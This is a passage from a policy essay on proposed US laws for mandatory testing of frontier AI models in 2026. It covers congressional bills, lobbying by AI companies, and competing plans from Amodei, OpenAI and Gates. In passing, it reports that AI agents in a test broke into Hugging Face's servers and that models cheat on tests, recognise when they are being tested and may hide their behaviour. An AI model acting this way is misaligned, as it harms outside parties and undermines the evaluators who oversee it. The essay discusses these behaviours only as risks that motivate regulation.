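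| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Pause advanced development until guidelines are in place; never build superintelligence | Oversight by a new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill comes closest to a straightforward testing law. The Senate sent it to Cruz's committee the day Hawley introduced it, and a year later he and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

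The Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), relies more on private auditors. A new under secretary of commerce could license organisations to assess AI companies, so developers could no longer pick any firm they liked. But requiring a danger to be "imminent" sets a high bar for stopping a company. A model that could help design a virus may be very dangerous even if no attack is close, and the company could argue in court that the government had acted too soon.

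The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that Trahan and Obernolte released in June. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the draft would have required the top developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits twice a year. According to Pillsbury, it would also have temporarily displaced certain state AI laws. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the act as turning one part of the draft into a bill, which lets members support the audits without voting on the whole package.

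Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Current models already outperform most people at some tasks and fail at others, so their ban would still need a testing programme, and a regulator would have to decide which tasks count and how to measure performance on them.

Support for audits doesn't always mean support for tests for severe dangers. Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, for example, proposed annual outside audits of high-risk systems to detect political bias, according to MeriTalk.

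### Why the bipartisan talks stalled

In early September the Cruz and Klobuchar bill looked like the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in Semafor that the senators might introduce it within a week. By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said that any committee work would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. No federal testing law had passed by early December.

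Preemption was probably one of the obstacles. Companies would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, and many Republicans agree with them. But a weak federal law that overrides state laws can leave the public worse off than no federal law. If Congress required only a yearly safety report and overrode all state laws on the subject, New York would lose its 72-hour deadline for reporting accidents and Illinois would lose its audits.

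Congress could instead set a minimum that states may exceed. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked Senate leaders for this in a letter signed with Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other groups. The groups also wanted mandatory independent audits and standards set by the government rather than the companies. A minimum would protect the state laws but leave companies with the patchwork that Trump complained about, so Republicans would have less reason to support the bill.

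Warner had a different objection. He called the Cruz and Klobuchar bill well-intentioned but told Reuters that much of it dealt with reporting incidents after they happened, according to The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*. The draft reportedly included a power to block unsafe models, so Warner may have seen another version or thought that power was too weak.

The election calendar made agreement harder. The House had only one working week left when Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September, and its speaker, Mike Johnson, said that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

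### The administration's case against new rules

Trump and his allies first argue that Chinese companies can catch up while American models wait for testers. How strong this argument is depends on the size of the American lead and the length of the wait. A 30-day review would matter little if American companies were a year ahead, but a lot if they were six weeks ahead. Testing during training would also cause less delay than testing a finished model. The argument is much stronger against an open-ended licensing process than against a test with a deadline.

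They also point to growth, because AI is driving investment and stock-market gains. Trump has warned voters not to "kill the Golden Goose". A law written in a hurry could slow useful products along with dangerous ones, as Paul feared.

Distrust of central regulators also stands in the way of a federal testing law. The White House's national AI framework of March 2026 rejected a new federal agency for AI, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*. Ralph Norman, a Republican congressman who wants limited government, agreed that voters want guardrails but said these would take a long time to work out. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would serve its own interests. His worry is reasonable, but it supports exempting small companies, as the state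 laws mostly do, and doesn't explain why the largest developers should have no duty to test.

Finally, the administration prefers to let companies police themselves. Companies know their models best and can act without waiting for Congress. "I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," Trump told reporters after the Accord's signing. The companies' uneven record of keeping earlier promises is the main reason to doubt that self-policing will be enough.

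A disagreement about how dangerous AI is underlies these arguments. Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Someone who believes that would see a testing law aimed at loss of control as mostly a burden. But his party takes the cyber risk seriously. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) warns of AI that can find unknown software flaws and carry out complex attacks with little human help.

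His administration has also intervened against a single company, imposing export controls on Anthropic's models in June. Trahan then complained that officials were deciding company by company who could use the newest model: "No law. No process. No oversight." A business that fears unpredictable government has at least as much reason to worry about such decisions as about a published test with a fixed deadline.

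### What companies ask for and what they pay for

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, the strictest state bill of 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down and, later, hire outside auditors. In August 2024 OpenAI told the bill's author that it would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should regulate these risks instead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month. Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, so in practice OpenAI's position meant having no such law for the time being.

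On 9 September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists common protocols for testing and independent assessment, alignment tests that a model must pass before deployment, and prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. OpenAI also backed four California bills under a strategy it called "reverse federalism", in which states create a baseline that Congress can copy later, although it had argued nearly the opposite about SB 1047.

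The Hugging Face attack may have changed minds at OpenAI. It also gave the company a reason to look responsible and a chance to influence the rules. Developers were already commenting on the Cruz and Klobuchar draft that week, so a law seemed more likely than usual. Days later, Altman said that he welcomed a federal framework but that OpenAI would start its own safety measures without waiting for one (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*).

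Anthropic's spending matches its public statements more closely, though not completely. The company lobbied against the ten-year moratorium and supported California's SB 53. By late 2025 it was spending $1.1 million a month on lobbying, about six times as much as at the start of Trump's second term, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026).

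Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, argues that Anthropic's federal lobbying undermines the essays of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Common Dreams, Bullock says Anthropic has promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October 2026 that would override some state laws and let the government block a model only when it poses imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei proposed a much stronger law on 30 November and promised to make it one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strict laws and says he would love to be wrong.

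He is right to judge Anthropic by which bills it supports, but he goes too far in saying that its whole lobbying record fits a company trying to avoid oversight. Anthropic fought the moratorium and backed a California law that applies to itself. The October draft's narrow power to block models resembles the FRONTIER Act's, so that limit alone doesn't prove bad faith.

AI companies and investors have put money into elections on both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a political group that launched in August 2025, wants one national framework instead of separate state laws. It started with more than $100 million in pledges from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which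 supports stricter oversight.

These sums are opening pledges and a single donation, so they don't show what each side spent on the midterms. They still matter for a testing law because most voters don't choose candidates on AI, and a legislator who sponsors a strict bill may reasonably fear a well-funded opponent more than a disappointed public. Brockman's money is not OpenAI's, but it is awkward for the company to ask Congress for strict rules while its president funds a campaign against a state legislator who wrote such rules.

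### What the new Congress can do from January 2027

Bills that haven't passed will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then chair the committees, including the one Cruz now controls, which handles most AI bills in the Senate. They can hold hearings, call executives to testify under oath, and subpoena test results and incident records. The public could learn far more this way than from the Accord's private audits, although companies can resist in court and ask to keep secrets out of the record.

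A Democratic majority can also block federal preemption of state laws by refusing to pass it. The administration could still challenge those laws in court, but companies that want a single set of national rules would have to offer Democrats something in return, which may be the new majority's best bargaining position.

Passing a testing law over Trump's opposition is much harder. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, so Democrats will need some Republican votes. If Trump vetoes the bill, Congress can override him only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Some Republicans, including Hawley, Kennedy and Obernolte, want AI rules, but it is harder for them to defy a president of their own party than to support a bill.

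Congress could attach a modest measure to a spending or defence bill that Trump doesn't want to veto. A statute and a larger budget for CAISI would be easiest to attach, since the House Science Committee backed both unanimously in June, but neither would force a company to hand over a model. Even if Congress passed a binding testing requirement this way, Trump's appointees would run the agency responsible for it until January 2029. Congress could question them and set deadlines, but it couldn't make them enforce the law vigorously.

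## Would mandatory testing work better?

Mandatory testing would probably work better than pledges at getting every leading company to test its models and at holding back models that fail. It would not make the tests more accurate, and a badly designed law could shield large companies from competition without making anyone safer. In November and December 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates published plans for stricter rules, which differ on who would test a model and who could stop it.

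### The argument for a legal duty

The case for mandatory testing rests on four claims:

1. A dangerous model can harm people who have no dealings with the company that built it.
2. Competition penalises a company that spends longer on testing than its rivals.
3. A company can withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive.
4. One careless company can cause serious harm, however careful the others are.

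If all four are true, companies will test less than the public needs, and promises won't reliably make up the difference. Events in 2026 support the first and third. Agents in a test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

Amodei relies on the fourth. He welcomed the White House Accord but argued that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The second claim is less obvious, because it implies that companies can rush even when they would all prefer to be careful.

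### Two companies racing to launch

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are about to launch rival models in a market worth $10 billion in profit. If they launch together, they earn $5 billion each. If only one company skips two months of testing, it launches first and earns $8 billion, leaving $2 billion for the other. Skipping the tests also risks an accident, which on average would cost that company $1 billion and everyone else $4 billion.

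| Profit in billions of dollars | Birch tests | Birch skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Alder tests | Alder 5, Birch 5 | Alder 2, Birch 7 |
| Alder skips the tests | Alder 7, Birch 2 | Alder 4, Birch 4 |

If Birch tests, Alder earns 7 by skipping the tests and 5 by testing. If Birch skips them, Alder earns 4 by doing the same and 2 by testing. Alder therefore earns more by skipping the tests whatever Birch does, and Birch has the same incentive. They both skip the tests and earn 4 each, although they would each have earned 5 if both had tested. Outsiders face an expected loss of $8 billion.

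An unenforced pledge doesn't change these numbers. If a regulator fines any company that skips the tests $3 billion and always catches offenders, skipping earns $4 billion instead of $7 billion when the other company tests, and $1 billion instead of $4 billion when it doesn't, so testing becomes the better choice in both cases. The fine has to exceed $2 billion to have this effect, or $4 billion if the regulator catches only half the offenders. California's maximum fine of $1 million would make almost no difference. A regulator that could block an untested launch wouldn't need a fine.

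Each company also earns $1 billion more under the common rule than when both rush, which is one reason a company might ask for regulation. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI also says it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

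The example leaves out some factors that make voluntary caution easier. Real companies launch many models, so they can respond to each other's behaviour over time, and careful testing may attract staff and customers. If lawsuits made Alder pay the full $5 billion expected cost of an accident, it would test even without a law requiring it. But courts act after the harm, victims may struggle to trace the harm to a particular model, and a company can't pay more than it owns. InfoCom reports that Amodei wants testing rules to supplement existing liability.

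### If the tests miss the danger

A legal duty to test does little good if the tests don't work. Testers already struggle to measure models that cheat or recognise a test, and the problem may get worse. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki predicts that today's main methods of checking a model's alignment will become less reliable as models improve, and that models will become more aware of being tested. If the tests are unreliable, an official pass could be worse than no test, because customers and governments might relax their own precautions.

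Instead of relying on a single score, a law could require stronger safeguards whenever tests can't rule out a serious danger, as Anthropic's own policy did for Claude Opus 4. Some harmless models would then carry unnecessary safeguards, a real drawback but probably a tolerable one. The approach works best against misuse, where a company can add filters. It is harder to know what precaution would be enough for a model that may be hiding its behaviour.

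### Would the largest companies benefit most?

Testing costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. A programme costing $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in annual sales and 40% at one with $50 million.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, raised a related objection to Amodei's plan. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argued that rules for laboratories with large legal teams would let established companies write the rules and shut others out. He also complained that Amodei had not explained who would oversee the officials who could shut a model down.

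Amodei's plan would apply only to companies developing models at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Training such a model is so expensive that any company able to do it can probably afford the tests, so this limit answers much of the worry about cost.

Mandatory testing doesn't stop a large developer from recommending tests that its own models pass easily. Sceptics already questioned Anthropic's motives when it called for a pause earlier in 2026, days after filing confidentially for its stock-market listing, Scientific American reports. A self-interested company can still propose a good rule, but legislators should have somebody else choose the tests. They could also require the regulator to publish its reasons, decide by a deadline and defend its decisions in court, which would partly answer Le Pogam's question about oversight.

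### Slow laws and scarce experts

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Meanwhile, AI development may be accelerating. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

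Tests also become outdated quickly. Pachocki notes that GPT-4 had largely outgrown the benchmarks researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. If Congress had written those benchmarks into law in 2020, companies would have been running largely useless tests three years later.

A law could require testing and let an agency choose and update the methods, but the agency would have to compete with developers for people who understand frontier models. If a government team could test two models at a time and needed six weeks for each, it could finish about 17 a year. If companies submitted 30, the agency would have to delay 13 of them, shorten the tests or find more testers. CAISI would need far more than its $10 million a year before Congress could sensibly make every release depend on its testing. Developers could pay for the expansion through a compulsory levy.

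### Developers the law can't reach

An American law can't make a Chinese developer test a model it trains and sells in China. According to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A single 90-day delay could therefore use up a quarter to half of that lead, and repeated delays could eliminate it.

Amodei's answer is to slow Chinese developers as well. InfoCom reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely. He also wants better protection for model weights and stricter measures against distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. If these controls fail, the delay will shrink American companies' lead. Those companies would still have fewer accidents, and it was their models that caused the escapes of 2026.

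Openly published model weights pose another difficulty, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. A test before publication therefore has to establish what the model can do without its safeguards and after further training. Gates wants to ban developers from releasing sufficiently powerful models in forms that let users remove the safeguards. This would address the danger more directly, but it would take useful tools away from researchers and small companies that can't train their own models.

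### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published his outline for a federal law on 30 November. Its five principles, as Mynavi News describes them, are:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as for public release. They would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would do the testing. Authorities could block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to society.
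3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with access like an employee's would check each company's safety practices.
4. **A waiting period.** A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. The responsible agency could extend the wait.
5. **Standards that rise with capability.** Authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a capability threshold without adequate safety and security.

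The second principle requires authorities to find that a model is too risky, but under the fifth, missing safeguards would be enough. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, adds that auditors would use simulated cyberattacks to check how well companies protect their model weights. The plan covers training and internal use, when most of the 2026 accidents happened, whereas American state laws mainly require companies to describe how they manage those risks.

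The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. Suppose each model could do the research needed to produce a better one in 30 days. Without a wait, a company could go through 12 generations in a year. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, it could go through only three or four, and people would have that time to study each model before it started work on the next.

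The waiting periods limit the number of generations but not how much each one improves. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI called the proposed periods "too fast" and said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The fifth principle could prevent that acceleration, but only if regulators set the thresholds low enough and were willing to enforce them.

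### OpenAI's capability thresholds

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Pachocki suggests that one milestone could be a successor to current tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning.

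OpenAI presented these limits as shared industry standards. Unless a legislature adopts them, a company could abandon them as it could any other pledge.

To decide where the thresholds lie, OpenAI wants to combine other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. A better model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. The usual formula is

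log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N],

where N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the correct one. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69. Its perplexity would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki published approximate scores for OpenAI's models. The middle column shows the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token that each score implies, assuming he used natural logarithms.

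| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

Unlike the computing thresholds in current laws, the measure captures gains from using computing more efficiently. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such gains.

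Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity scores have serious weaknesses. Developers use different test data, and his own figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so other companies can't reproduce them. A score also doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous skill. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that floor, a small fall in perplexity could accompany a large jump in ability.

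The most serious weakness of perplexity as the basis for a legal limit is that it doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Teaching a model to reason step by step greatly increases what it can do without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore stop pretraining just short of the limit and keep making the model more capable in other ways.

A limit would also give companies a reason to seek a bad score, perhaps by choosing test text that their models predict poorly. A regulator would have to choose the text and keep it secret. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki did not set an initial limit or a date. Perplexity seems more useful for triggering closer testing than for deciding whether a company may proceed.

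### Gates's proposal

In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, Bill Gates urged lawmakers on 4 December to make AI their top priority. According to Fried's *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* (2026), Gates wants companies to share safety evaluations with the government before releasing their most advanced models, and he wants federal regulators to have the power to enforce restrictions. Asianet Newsable's *Bill Gates Urges US Congress to Prioritize AI Action and Safety* reports that the evaluations would particularly cover biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks.

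Gates also proposes a central body in the executive branch to direct AI policy across federal agencies. The body could develop independent standards for evaluating models, according to Uno TV's *Bill Gates propone 7 medidas para regular la inteligencia artificial*. Those standards would matter because a company that only has to share its own evaluations can share weak ones. It is unclear whether the body would enforce the rules itself or coordinate the agencies that did.

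| | Amodei | OpenAI | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would assess the model? | Government agencies or licensed testers, with embedded evaluators | Developers, using shared measures | Developers, who would share their evaluations with the government |
| When would the rules apply? | From the start of training | Before development passes a threshold | Before release |
| What could stop a model? | Unacceptable risk, or inadequate safeguards at a threshold | Inadequate safeguards at a threshold | Safeguards that users could remove, or another federal restriction |
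| Who would enforce the rules? | Government | Not settled | Federal regulators |

Gates says he agrees with both Amodei's essay and OpenAI's, so he would presumably accept stricter rules than those in his letter. Amodei's plan is the strongest of the three on testing because it has outsiders do the tests and lets the government act on what they find.

### Private testers with a government licence

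Amodei's plan and the FRONTIER Act in Congress would both let government-licensed private organisations do the mandatory tests. (California will approve auditors but doesn't require developers to use them.) The government would decide what a test has to establish, and private testers would develop the methods. They could pay higher salaries and hire faster than a government agency.

Mandatory testing can fail if developers choose and pay their testers. Suppose one licensed tester fails 20% of the models it examines and another fails 2%. Most developers will prefer the second, and the strict tester will have to relax its standards or lose business. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers paid them to rate mortgage securities that later collapsed.

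A regulator could avoid this by assigning the testers and paying them from a levy on developers. It would still need a way to tell good testers from bad ones, and serious accidents are too rare for it to judge testers by their records. It could give the testers a model with a hidden flaw and see who finds it. It could also retest some models itself and withdraw licences from testers that missed obvious problems.

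The government would need enough experts to do this checking, but far fewer than if it tested every model itself. It should also keep the final decision on whether to block a model. A private tester would find it hard to deny a customer billions of dollars in revenue, and the public would have few ways to hold the tester accountable for a wrong decision.

### Why some people want a ban

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, think case-by-case regulation is bound to fail. According to Common Dreams, they argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become, so Amodei's plan could let companies carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

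Even a fairly good test may be inadequate if one mistake is enough for a catastrophe. Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time, and companies submit ten such models. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous model passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A superintelligent system would be harder to catch, since it might understand the test better than the people running it.

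Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence permanently. Sanders compares a slowdown to easing off the accelerator while racing towards a cliff, and wants to "hit the brakes", according to Common Dreams. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and thinks people would lose great benefits. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, which is another promise that depends on the company's own judgment.

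A ban would need tests too, but they could be easier, because regulators can more readily measure whether a system outperforms people at a wide range of tasks than prove that it will never escape human control. Easier testing is a good reason to consider a ban even if safety testing remains unreliable, though it doesn't solve the problem of foreign developers.

A testing law is closer to a ban if it puts the burden of proof on the company. Suppose no developer may pass a threshold until it has shown that it can control the model. If nobody knows how to show that, the law works as a ban until somebody does. The main remaining disagreements are about how much evidence would be enough and whether people should build superintelligence even if they could control it.

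### What voluntary schemes do better

Companies can act faster than legislatures. METR's embedded evaluators started work at Anthropic about a month after Amodei promised to admit them, while Congress still hadn't passed a testing law by December. A voluntary arrangement can also cover developers in several countries without waiting for each government to legislate.

Companies can try out a rule before it becomes law. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait before using it to make future models more capable. During the wait, it can still use the model for safety and security research if it has found the model safe to use internally. The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law, but the trial could still be informative. If researchers are still finding serious problems near the end of the 14 days, the wait is probably too short. If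 staff start describing ordinary research as safety work, the law will need a tighter exemption.

Anthropic and OpenAI have given their embedded evaluators different terms, which creates another natural experiment. Legislators could ask which evaluators found more problems, which restrictions hindered them and how much the access cost, then make the more effective terms compulsory. To avoid tying companies to today's methods, they could let a company use a new test if it showed the regulator that the test found at least as many dangers as the old one.

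Voluntary experiments can inform later rules only if companies share the results, including the unflattering ones. A company that expects Congress to copy its practices also has a reason to avoid expensive experiments, or to try only those that would hurt its rivals more than itself. Legislators could weaken that incentive by setting a date for binding rules in advance. A company that refused to experiment would then have to follow rules based on other companies' experience.
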